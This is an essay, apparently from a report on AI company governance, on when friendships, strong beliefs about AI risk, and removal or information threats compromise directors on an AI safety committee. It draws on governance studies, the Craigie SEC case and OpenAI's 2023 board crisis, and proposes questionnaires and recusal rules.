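A director who wants no job, grant or further board seat from anyone at the company may still be close to the people who run it. Neither exchange automatically bars a director from counting as independent because of a friendship, and even after *Oracle*, *Beam* and *Sandys*, Delaware judges decide case by case whether a relationship is too close. A board that wants to settle this before a vote rather than after a lawsuit has to ask about friendships itself.

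### How a friendship changes a vote

The most obvious effect of friendship is embarrassment. A director who votes to halt a release is telling the chief executive, in front of his colleagues, that he misjudged a danger. If she is having dinner with him on Saturday, she may ask her questions more gently or save them for the next meeting.

Trust is harder to notice. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) quotes the sociologist Brian Uzzi's observation that a social relationship "disposes one to interpret favorably another's intentions and actions". If the head of research tells the board that an alarming test result came from a fault in the test, a director who doesn't know him would probably ask to see the test run again. A director who has found him honest for 20 years may take his word for it, even though he could be honestly mistaken.

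A director may also fear losing her place in a group. If she and the managers go to the same conferences, sit on the same charity boards and have the same old colleagues, she could lose many friendships at once by voting against them. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, found that chief executives with a "friend of a friend" on the board were paid more, but those with a direct friend there were not. They suggest that directors with visible ties hold back on pay because they fear public outrage. Both kinds of connection were associated with fewer forced departures, so publicity may limit the pay a director approves for a friend without making her more willing to dismiss him.

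### Counting what people have in common

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, checked whether a director and a chief executive shared a university, military service, a region of birth, an academic subject or an industry. A shared university counted only if the two were born within three years of each other, and so had probably overlapped there. They classed a director with two or more of these ties as "socially dependent". One of the two ties could be indirect, through a third director who had two ties to the director and two to the chief executive.

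Hwang and Kim studied the boards of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, from 1996 to 2005. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. When Hwang and Kim also required directors to be socially independent, the share fell to 62%. At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors were independent by the usual definition and five by the stricter one. One of the five who met only the usual definition came from the chief executive's home town, had gone to the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

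A conventionally independent board majority made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. A majority that was also socially independent was associated with pay $3.3 million lower, against an average of $12.8 million. Tung reports that chief executives were 3.7% less likely to leave office if the board lacked such a majority. Boards without one also seemed to react less to poor results when deciding whether to replace the chief executive, but Tung notes that this finding was not statistically significant.

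Hwang and Kim checked how the companies did afterwards and found that the extra pay went with worse results. This doesn't fit well with the possibility that companies that are hard to run pay more and also need friendlier boards. Tung's own reservation is that Hwang and Kim did not control for other known influences on pay, such as how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office.

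The two-tie rule would work badly at an AI company. If the chief executive studied computer science and has spent a career in AI, anyone else who did the same has two ties to him, even if they have never met. The rule would exclude most of the people who can follow a safety report. Tung doubts that any list of shared experiences could work and would leave the question to judges. That approach seems right for shared backgrounds, but a board can also ask whether two people spend time together.

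Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, came closer to measuring contact. They counted a tie if a director and the chief executive sat on another board together, had previously worked for the same company, had attended the same institution at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. In their data on 2,083 American companies from 2000 to 2007, about one in six directors, excluding chief executives, had such a tie.

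Companies in trouble may choose different directors, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. So Fracassi and Tate studied what happened when directors died or retired. Companies gained more value after losing a director with ties to the chief executive than after losing one without. Companies with many such ties also made more takeovers, and their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids.

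The damage was concentrated where shareholders had weak rights, which suggests that other checks can partly make up for a friendly board. A company whose founders can outvote everyone else on general matters may have few such checks.

Stricter independence rules don't seem to have reduced directors' ties to chief executives. Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of connected directors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) presents evidence that companies met the new requirements by replacing insiders with outside directors who had ties to the chief executive.

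### What a friendly board is good for

Directors advise as well as monitor, and they need information to advise well. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who gets better advice when he shares information with the board, but also closer supervision. He may therefore withhold information from a tough board, in which case shareholders can do better with a friendlier board because he tells it more.

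Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, tested this idea on takeovers. The figures here come from an earlier version, Schmidt's 2009 dissertation, which covers 7,154 deals. Social ties raised the buyer's share return around the announcement by 1.91 percentage points when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, for instance because the business was complex or the chief executive inexperienced. They lowered it by 1.38 points when the chief executive needed watching, for instance because the company had a lot of spare cash and he was hard to remove.

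The extreme deals in the dissertation matter more for catastrophic risk. Among takeovers that cost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion, 64% involved a chief executive with a social tie to the board, compared with 31% of all deals in the same years. About 58% of the deals that gained more than $1 billion also involved such a tie. An investor who owns many companies might accept large losses on some deals in exchange for large gains on others, but people who could die in the worst case would not, because no gain from another AI release would make up for it.

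There is also evidence against outsiders at companies that are hard to understand. Tung describes a study by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas of companies that new rules had forced to add independent directors. A 10% increase in independent directors was associated with a return on assets 1.3% higher where outsiders could easily get information, and 1.7% lower where information was hardest to get. Advanced AI companies are surely among the harder ones to understand. However, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas measured how hard it was to get information by how well stock analysts predicted profits, and a director can demand documents that an analyst never sees.

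Theorists disagree about how friendly a board should be with the chief executive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a model in which shareholders want a mildly friendly board if the chief executive is well informed and a mildly hostile one otherwise, because hostile directors investigate for themselves. By that reasoning, an AI company should favour friendly directors, since its managers know far more than any outsider.

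*Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) reaches a different answer because, in its model, the chief executive designs the evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a new product could be worth anything from minus $10 billion to $10 billion, with every value equally likely. The chief executive wants growth enough to launch any product that would lose less than $4 billion. He commissions a test that reports only "pass" or "fail", and it passes every product he would launch. Products that pass are worth $3 billion on average, so a board that only wants to avoid an expected loss approves them all, including those that would lose money.

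A more cautious board insists on an expected gain of at least $5 billion. The chief executive then has to raise the pass mark to zero so that the products that pass average $5 billion, and this blocks every loss-making product. But the same caution does harm when everyone already knows what a project is worth, because this board would turn down a certain gain of $3 billion.

AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own new models, so a release looks more like the first case. Gregor and Michaeli also list social connections with the chief executive as one reason a board may be too keen to expand.

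All these results concern value to shareholders, but they suggest that friendship helps when the directors know something useful, the chief executive wants roughly what everyone affected wants, and he would not tell a stranger the facts. Choosing which start-up to buy might meet those conditions. A vote on a dangerous release usually won't, because the chief executive badly wants approval and outsiders bear much of the risk. A company could therefore keep a friend of the chief executive on its board for her advice but leave her off the safety committee.

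### The Craigie case

James Craigie ran Church & Dwight, an NYSE-listed consumer goods maker, until 2015 and chaired its board until 2019. The board then classified him as independent. According to the SEC's *James R. Craigie* (2024), he was by then a close friend of one of the company's executives. Their holidays together included six trips across eight countries, and Craigie spent more than $100,000 to bring the executive and the executive's spouse along.

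The company's questionnaire gave examples of relationships that might matter, such as consulting, charitable and family ties, but did not mention friendship. It then asked whether directors had "any other relationship" with the company or its management. Cooley PubCo (2024) reports that Craigie answered no in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The SEC alleged that he had also told the executive to keep quiet about their friendship.

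In 2022 the board began looking for a new chief executive, and one candidate was Craigie's friend, an executive at the company. At board meetings Craigie was among those who voiced doubts about the internal candidates, including his friend. But he also proposed an outsider who was the executive's close friend and former boss, and told the executive that this could lead to the top job later. The company learned of Craigie's friendship with the executive in 2023 and halted the search, and the chief executive put off retiring.

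The SEC relied on section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 14a-9, which forbid materially misleading proxy statements. Because Craigie stayed silent, the company had told shareholders that he was independent. Without admitting or denying the allegations, he agreed to pay $175,000 and not to serve as an officer or director of a public company for five years.

The director's offence was hiding the friendship rather than having it. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Enforcement Action Against Church & Dwight Director* (2024) finds little guidance in the settlement on when a friendship ends a director's independence, and concludes that directors must answer questionnaires honestly. The rule concerns what a company tells shareholders in proxy statements, so it would not normally apply to an AI company that has not gone public.

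The usual checks were unlikely to catch Craigie. The exchange tests cover what a director receives, but Craigie was the one paying. Hwang and Kim's measure would also have missed the tie, because the friend was not the chief executive. The minutes would have shown a director criticising an executive, which is normally a good sign.

### Circles around AI companies

The people who start, fund and oversee AI companies have often worked together before. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the trust in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

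Funders can belong to the same social circle as a company's staff. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

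None of this is evidence that anyone acted badly. A new field has few people at first, so the ones who worried early about its dangers knew each other. Open Philanthropy's disclosure is a better model than most company questionnaires because it named the people and described the ties, which let readers judge for themselves.

Nearly every well-qualified candidate will probably know somebody at the company, so an assessor should consider how well the candidate knows that person and whether the decision before the board would hurt that person.

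### The questionnaire

A director can't be expected to guess which acquaintances matter. The company's lawyers should attach a list of names: the founders, senior executives, other directors, anyone who appoints directors, the heads of research and safety testing, and the largest investors and donors. Then they should ask:

1. Whom on the list did you know before anyone approached you about this board, and how did you meet?
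2. When did you overlap with any of them as colleagues, students, co-authors or housemates?
3. In the past three years, have you taken a holiday or stayed overnight with any of them, other than on company business? Who paid?
4. How often do you see or message each of them privately?
5. Do you own anything with any of them, such as a house, a boat or a company?
6. On which other boards, charities or grant panels do you serve together, and has either of you approved money for the other?
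7. Whom on the list have you mentored or recommended for a job, and who has done the same for you?
8. Which close friends do you have in common?
9. Have you fallen out with any of them? A grudge can bend a vote too.
10. Has anyone asked you not to mention a relationship?

Question 3 would have forced Craigie either to reveal the trips or to tell a much plainer lie than answering "no" when asked about "any other relationship". The people on the list who work for the company should answer the same questions about the director. Two friends can still agree to lie, but each then has to trust the other to repeat the lie every year.

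Public records can confirm some of the answers. Proxy statements list directors' other boards, American charities' tax returns name their trustees, and many funders publish their grants. Academic papers show who has written with whom, and property and company registers may reveal shared ownership. A careful assistant could check most of this in a day or two.

The search should cover only ties through work, money and institutions. Following directors' families on social media would turn up mostly gossip. Only the company's lawyer and one director from outside the circle need to see the full answers. The rest of the board can see a summary of any tie that matters.

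### Disclose, step aside or stay off the committee

Cooley PubCo asks whether an occasional dinner, a weekend away or a holiday together is acceptable, but neither the exchanges nor the SEC's settlement gives a numerical limit. A safety committee still needs a rule it can readily apply. Under the rule proposed here, two people are close if in the past three years they have gone on holiday together, lived together, owned something expensive together or met privately about once a month. These cut-offs are a judgement, and another board might reasonably choose others.

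| Tie | Response |
|---|---|
| Past overlap at work or university, a shared board, or occasional social contact | Disclose it to the board before she joins, and again before any vote that affects the other person |
| Close to someone who proposed the decision, answers for the work under review or would take the blame for a mistake | Recusal: she answers questions, then leaves before the discussion and the vote |
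| Close to the chief executive, a founder who helps run the company, or the head of research | She may not serve on the safety committee |
| Hid a tie that the questionnaire asked about | She may not count as independent for any purpose |

The second row is stricter than Delaware's statute, under which a friendship counts only if the friend has a material interest in the decision. A security chief who missed a weakness may dread the vote even with no money at stake. The third row follows from the second, because a friend of the chief executive would have to leave the room for almost everything the committee does.

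Under this rule, a researcher who shared an office with the chief executive ten years ago and now sees him at two conferences a year only has to disclose the relationship. If they still rent a house together every August, she can't serve on the committee, even if she challenges him forcefully in meetings.

A friendship with someone whose job is to find problems should be judged differently. *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) suggests that such ties might help directors learn things about the chief executive they would not otherwise hear, although a chief executive could also use them to fill the board with allies. A director who has known the head of safety testing for years may get a call on the night a model does something frightening. She should disclose the friendship and vote on the release, but step aside if the board is deciding whether the testing was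 any good.

If two members of a three-person safety committee are close to the head of security, their recusals would leave only one member to judge every weakness that executive reports. The company should count these ties before it appoints anyone, and name a substitute without them for each member likely to step aside.

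## Handling strong beliefs about AI

A director who owns no shares, wants no job from the company and knows none of its managers may still approve every release because she is sure that AI will soon cure most diseases, or oppose every release because she is sure that it will kill everyone. None of the automatic bars at either exchange concerns beliefs, and Delaware's statute defines a disinterested director by her interests and relationships.

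Directors' beliefs matter more in a vote on a dangerous model than in most board business. Directors who read the same accounts will usually agree on roughly how much cash the company has, but they may disagree a hundredfold about the chance of a catastrophe after reading the same safety report, because there are no past AI catastrophes to base an estimate on.

### Interest, bias and prior commitment

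A director has an interest if she stands to gain or lose from a decision, for example through her shares or her job. She has a bias if her beliefs make her lean towards one result. She has a prior commitment if a belief settles the decision in advance because she will not weigh evidence against that belief.

Bias and prior commitment are easy to confuse because both can come with an extreme opinion. An example helps separate them. Suppose directors should halt a release if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1%, roughly the public's threshold in the earlier example. One director initially puts the chance at 0.1%. The testers then report a result that is 20 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Her odds rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50, so her estimate is now about 2% and she should vote to halt.

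Suppose directors will approve a model only if they think the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1%. A director who starts at 20% would need a test result about 25 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one before she could approve. Testers might plausibly produce such a result, so evidence could change her vote. A director who starts at one in a million would vote against approval only after a result about 10,000 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Few safety tests are that decisive, so in practice she is close to committed to approving, even if she sincerely promises to listen.

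In practice, directors don't multiply odds, and testers rarely know how much more likely a result is from a dangerous model than from a safe one. But an assessor can still ask a director what evidence would change her vote, and consider whether anyone could produce that evidence in time.

### When directors share the chief executive's politics

The best evidence on shared beliefs in boardrooms concerns party politics. Lee, Lee and Nagarajan (*Birds of a feather*, 2014) used political donations to estimate the political leanings of chief executives and independent directors at 2,695 American companies from 1996 to 2009. They then measured how closely the directors matched their chief executive.

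Companies whose boards were politically closer to the chief executive had lower market values and operating profits. Their boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly, and the chief executive's pay depended less on results. Accounting fraud was also more likely. *When the Board Agrees with the CEO's Politics, Oversight Suffers* (The Conference Board, 2014), a summary of the research, reports that a small increase in alignment raised the marginal probability of high-profile fraud by 3%. The effects were strongest on small boards that often dealt with the chief executive, and a safety committee may well fit that description.

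Neither other similarities among directors nor the local supply of directors explained these results. Lee and colleagues present evidence that these donations reflected beliefs rather than attempts to win favours.

Alignment may have benefits too. In *Similarity Breeds Trust* (2025), Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues applied a similar measure to American companies from 2000 to 2019. Companies with more closely aligned boards had a lower risk of a sudden share-price crash. They were also more likely to sell acquisitions that had turned out badly and to admit losses on their assets. The researchers suggest that a chief executive gives bad news more readily to directors who share his politics.

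Nobody could observe those conversations, so Dasgupta and colleagues used the expansion of Sinclair, a conservative television group, as a cause of alignment unrelated to how a company was run. When Sinclair entered a county, local directors moved towards the Republican Party, while chief executives did not noticeably move. The study still found a link between alignment and lower crash risk.

However, that link appeared only where outsiders could discipline the managers, for instance because institutional investors owned much of the company. Where outsiders had little power, aligned boards protected failing chief executives and the company lost value.

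Neither study covers opinions about AI, and both mostly measure outcomes for shareholders. A shared belief about whether the company's product could end civilisation might affect directors more or less than a shared political party does.

Boards can also grow more uniform over time. The Strategic Management Society's *Incoming CEOs' political views may drive director departure in a firm* describes research in which directors tended to leave when a chief executive with opposing politics arrived, though less so if the two had worked together before. *Selection or Socialization* (Hudson, 2025) finds that senior executives move closer to their chief executive's ideology the longer they serve together. Directors spend less time with the chief executive than senior executives do, but this finding is still a good reason to ask directors about their beliefs every year.

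### Climate scientists, expert panels and judges

Organisations that rely on experts have faced this problem for decades, because almost anyone who knows a subject well has opinions about it. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. A strongly held view counts as bias, which the IPCC manages by choosing authors with different perspectives. An author who firmly believes she is right but gains nothing personally has no conflict.

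The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, make the same distinction. Their agreement with the IPCC is weaker evidence than it looks, because an IPCC background paper records that outside reviewers had suggested borrowing from the Academies' policy.

The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) also normally allows experts with a bias to serve on a committee, but not if they are "totally committed to a particular point of view" and unwilling to consider evidence against it, or if others could reasonably think so. Two further rules would suit an AI company. The first is that a fixed public position counts only as bias, but an expert who is also the current president of a society that promotes that position may have a conflict of interest, because she owes the society a duty. The second is that nobody should serve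 on a committee whose main purpose is to judge their own work.

The National Academies' newer *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) covers the boards that oversee the Academies' research programmes. These boards are a closer match for a company's safety committee. Under the policy, a member with a financial conflict may not take part in the decision. A member who has published an opinion on a central issue takes part fully, but must tell the others about the opinion when they start to discuss the issue, so her colleagues can allow for it.

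Balance is hard to achieve even when the rules require it. CSPI, an American consumer group, examined the Academies' expert panels and reported serious breaches of the rules on conflicts of interest and balance. It counted 66 scientists with pro-industry positions and nine with close links to environmental or public-interest groups. The Academies replied that CSPI's definition of a conflict would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. An AI company could have the same problem, because whoever chooses its directors also decides what counts as balance.

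Judges have a stricter duty to be impartial than directors do, but they aren't expected to take office without opinions about the law. Minnesota, which elects its judges, used to forbid judicial candidates to announce their views on disputed legal or political issues. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule as a violation of free speech in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002).

Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion separates three meanings of impartiality. The first, which is the traditional meaning, is that a judge favours neither party. The second is that she has no preconceptions about the law, which Scalia considered neither possible nor desirable. He quoted William Rehnquist's remark that a justice with a completely blank mind on the constitution would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". The third is that she is open-minded, so a good argument could still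 change her opinions.

Scalia also distinguished a stated view from a promise. A candidate who says a law is valid can later change her mind, but if she has promised to uphold it, ruling against it would break her word. Minnesota banned such promises under a separate rule, which nobody had challenged. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, thought judges would be especially reluctant to contradict their campaign statements. Scalia doubted that those statements constrained a judge more than her earlier rulings did.

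The comparison with directors is limited because the case was about what a state may stop candidates from saying, not who makes a good judge. Judges also hear both sides, and a higher court can usually correct their mistakes, while a board hears mostly from managers, decides in private and cannot undo a catastrophe. So a company has reason to test its directors' open-mindedness more carefully than a state tests its judges'.

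### Effective altruists and accelerationists

The most prominent argument about directors' beliefs concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of whom rank an AI catastrophe among the world's biggest problems. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' attachment to the movement. Two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to it, but those ties alone cannot explain the decision because it also needed the other two directors' votes.

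A bloc is a concern even if its beliefs are correct. Suppose three directors each have an 80% chance of judging a release correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they trust the same forecasters and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single director.

Members of a movement may share friends, employers and funders as well as beliefs. A director who would lose her research grant and half her friends by approving a release has a personal stake in the decision, which the checks on career dependence and friendship should identify.

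All of this applies equally to directors with a strong belief in rapid progress. Supporters of "effective accelerationism" want technology to advance as fast as possible. They may be harder to notice on a technology company's board, where enthusiasm for new products is normal. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, then a director of Meta, argued in a manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths. His firm also invested in AI companies, so his financial interests matched his beliefs. An assessor doesn't need to work out which came first, because the checks on shares and business ties apply to the investments whatever he believes.

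There is also a good argument for wanting directors with firm convictions. A director who votes to halt a profitable release disappoints the investors, the chief executive and every employee who hoped to sell shares. She will probably give in to them if she has only a mild preference for caution, but she may hold firm if she has believed for ten years that such a model could kill millions of people.

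A ban on strong views would also leave a poor choice between people who had never thought about catastrophic risk and people who had thought about it but kept quiet. A director with no view must still vote. If she objects only once somebody proves that a model is dangerous, she is in effect taking the strong position that unproven risks are zero.

A company can appoint directors with firm beliefs about AI as long as they don't all hold the same ones. Conviction helps a director withstand pressure, but a group whose members all share the same beliefs is less reliable. However, a chief executive may find a divided committee easier to handle, since he needs to persuade only the members who already lean towards his view. A company could reduce this problem by letting a minority of the committee demand further tests.

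### Paul Christiano at OpenAI

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. He also became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and worked on testing AI models for the American government.

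Christiano disclosed his beliefs when he joined. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's own safety practices.

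His warnings grew sharper in November. Speaking in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. In an interview published the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

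In the same interview, he called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought the security work might take six to 12 months, accepted that few people shared his view, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

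An assessor looking for a conflicting interest would begin with Christiano's old job at OpenAI. It ended about five years before his appointment, outside the exchanges' three-year look-back period, but she should ask whether he kept any financial stake in the company. She should also ask who funds the Alignment Research Center and whether its work depends on access to OpenAI's models. Christiano was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so she should check for remaining ties to that rival. His government post could also divide his loyalties, and the Foundation says that in that post he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. She would need to ask the same questions if he held the opposite opinions about AI.

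The National Academies' rule about judging one's own work raises a narrower problem, because Christiano helped invent training on human feedback and the committee may have to consider whether that method makes a model safe enough. According to Field, Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard the method as a temporary fix, so Christiano does not seem protective of it. Another member could still lead that review.

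Christiano has a bias in the National Academies' sense, and he has described it with unusual precision. The Foundation treats his outlook as a qualification because it wants directors "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". His 10% estimate covers a takeover by any company's AI, so someone who believes it could still approve an OpenAI release that added very little to the danger.

His position on training algorithms comes closer to a prior commitment, because the committee might have to consider that question. But he named a condition, better security, that would change his mind. His one-year estimate also more than doubled in about ten weeks, and he gave reasons, which Constantin reports included hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. This suggests that he responds to evidence, but the evidence here was alarming, so an assessor would also want to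 know what could lower his estimate.

She would also need to record what each estimate covers. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Christiano's estimate of perhaps 20% for a broader outcome, in which AI stops people from living normally within a year, whether through a takeover or collateral damage. This could seem to contradict the 10% estimate.

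Wilkins objects that someone with these fears should not help oversee an AI company at all. Christiano answers that OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". That may prove too hopeful, but if everyone who feared a catastrophe refused to serve, the people who didn't fear one would make all the decisions. In any case, an independence finding concerns whether he can weigh evidence once he has the seat, not whether he should want it.

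The committee's balance also depends on its other members. It would be unfair to examine the beliefs of the one director who published his numbers and ignore those of colleagues who published none.

### A rule for beliefs

Every candidate for a safety committee, including anyone who claims to have no opinion, should answer the same questions in writing before joining and once a year afterwards:

1. How likely do you think an AI catastrophe is in the next year and the next ten years, and what do you count as a catastrophe?
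2. What have you said in public about releasing, pausing or regulating AI?
3. Which movements or campaigns on AI have you joined, funded or led?
4. Have you promised anyone how you will vote?
5. What test result would make you oppose a release that you expected to support, or support one that you expected to oppose?
6. When did you last change your mind about AI, and why?

The fifth question is the most useful, and the committee can ask it again before each important vote. A member might write that she will vote to halt if amateurs with the model complete a dangerous laboratory procedure twice as often as amateurs without it. If the testers then find that amateurs complete it three times as often with the model and she still votes for release, she owes her colleagues an explanation, though she may have a good one, such as a fault in the test.

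A director who has already made up her mind can still claim to be persuadable by naming a condition that can't be met, such as saying she would approve any model proven never to cause harm. The condition she names should therefore be one that could be met before the vote.

A reasonable minimum for balance on a committee of five is one member who expects serious danger from AI and one who doubts it, both with enough technical knowledge to argue with the testers. Balance doesn't require equal numbers on each side or a seat for every opinion, and no member should act as a movement's delegate. The company should publish a summary of the members' views so that outsiders can judge the balance.

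The table applies the rule to some possible answers.

| Answer | What it reveals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "This model is probably too dangerous to release" | Bias | She discloses it and votes |
| "Halting this model would cost lives" | Bias | She discloses it and votes |
| "Halting it would cost lives, and my fund owns 5% of our chip supplier" | Bias and an interest | The company treats the fund's stake like any other business tie |
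| "I chair a campaign to ban models like this" | Bias and a duty to the campaign | She gives up one of the two posts |
| "I have no opinion on catastrophic risk" | Nothing yet | Experts on both sides brief her, and she answers question 5 again |
| "I have promised to oppose every release" | Prior commitment | She may not serve on the committee |
| "The fears are nonsense, so I don't read the safety reports" | Prior commitment | She may not serve on the committee |

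A company should disqualify a director for her beliefs only if her conduct proves that she refuses to weigh evidence, for example if she has promised her vote or refuses to read reports. The National Academies also exclude anyone whom others reasonably perceive as closed-minded. That rule may work for a panel of scientists, but at a company, a chief executive who wanted to get rid of a critic could create that perception himself.

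## Checking who appoints, removes and informs the director

An open-minded director with no shares in the company and no friends there can still fail to stop a dangerous release. The people she opposes may be able to remove her, or she may never hear about the danger. After checking a director's ties, an assessor should therefore also check who appoints, removes and informs her.

### Why an honest director might wait

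The risk of being removed can sway even a director who doesn't care about keeping her seat for her own sake. Suppose she has the deciding vote on this month's model, which has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and on next year's, which she expects to have a 2% chance. If she blocks this month's model, there is a 50% chance that the chief executive's allies will replace her with someone who would approve next year's.

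Blocking the first model removes a 0.5% risk now but adds a 1% risk (half of 2%) next year. If she cares only about the public, she should approve the first model and save her objection for the second. She could reason the same way every year, because there may always be a worse model ahead. If nobody could remove her, she would block both.

The drawback is that companies sometimes need to remove a director who is lazy, confused or wrong. A fixed term, during which others can remove her only for misconduct, is a reasonable compromise because it leaves the company with a bad director for a few years at most.

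### The cost of finding things out

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) found that adding independent directors hurt companies that outsiders struggled to understand. This is unusually good evidence because new rules had forced companies to add them. When companies choose their own directors, as they normally do, one in trouble may add outsiders to reassure investors, so outsiders can seem to harm companies that were already struggling.

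The researchers considered how many stock analysts followed each company, how much the analysts disagreed, and how large the errors in their forecasts were. On average across all the companies, adding outside directors made little difference to performance.

Performance here means profits and share prices, so the study doesn't show that outsiders make a hard-to-understand company more dangerous. But a lack of information probably weakens oversight of catastrophic risk too. A director who judges every model correctly but hears about only half of the dangerous ones stops no more of them than one who hears about all of them but misjudges half.

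A company can make it easier for outside directors to get information by giving them staff, documents and direct access to the testers. Appointing more insiders, who already know what is going on, would lose too much independence in catastrophic-risk decisions, because the insiders are the people who want the release. The study did not test giving outsiders this support, though doing so fits its results.

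### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Three of the four, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, counted as independent and held no equity in OpenAI. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was the company's chief scientist. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, but gave no example.

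Formally, these directors were very secure in their positions. A charity controlled the company, so no shareholder could vote them out. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon championed the effort to bring Altman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, and after two days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

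Meanwhile Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America recounts. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

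On 21 November the board gave in. Altman and Bret Taylor later told the staff that the new board would consist of Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman also said that the company had not lost a single employee.

The threat worked because the employees could leave together for an employer with the money and computers to put them straight back to work. The directors could have kept their seats but might have had no company left to oversee. The usual independence tests would not reveal this weakness because it doesn't involve the directors' own ties.

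The crisis is weaker evidence of how a vote on a dangerous model would go. Dismissing a popular founder threatened everyone's job and shares, whereas delaying one release by a month would not. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. Employees might have been slower to sign if the board had shown them a test result that had frightened the directors.

### Trust or safety?

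In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary when the review ended in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct did not require them to dismiss him.

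According to the summary, the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. This counts against the popular story that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous model.

OpenAI did not publish the report behind the summary (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. A Delaware judge who followed *Oracle* might have required them to prove their independence before relying on their conclusion.

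Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary suggests, because a board learns about safety largely through the chief executive. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes another example, from Murati's deposition for the Musk trial. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth.

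This is one witness's account, and Murati now runs a rival company, but she supported Altman's return in 2023, so she is not an obvious enemy. If she is right, a director who relied on the chief executive to say which models had passed review could have been wrong about a release through no fault of their own.

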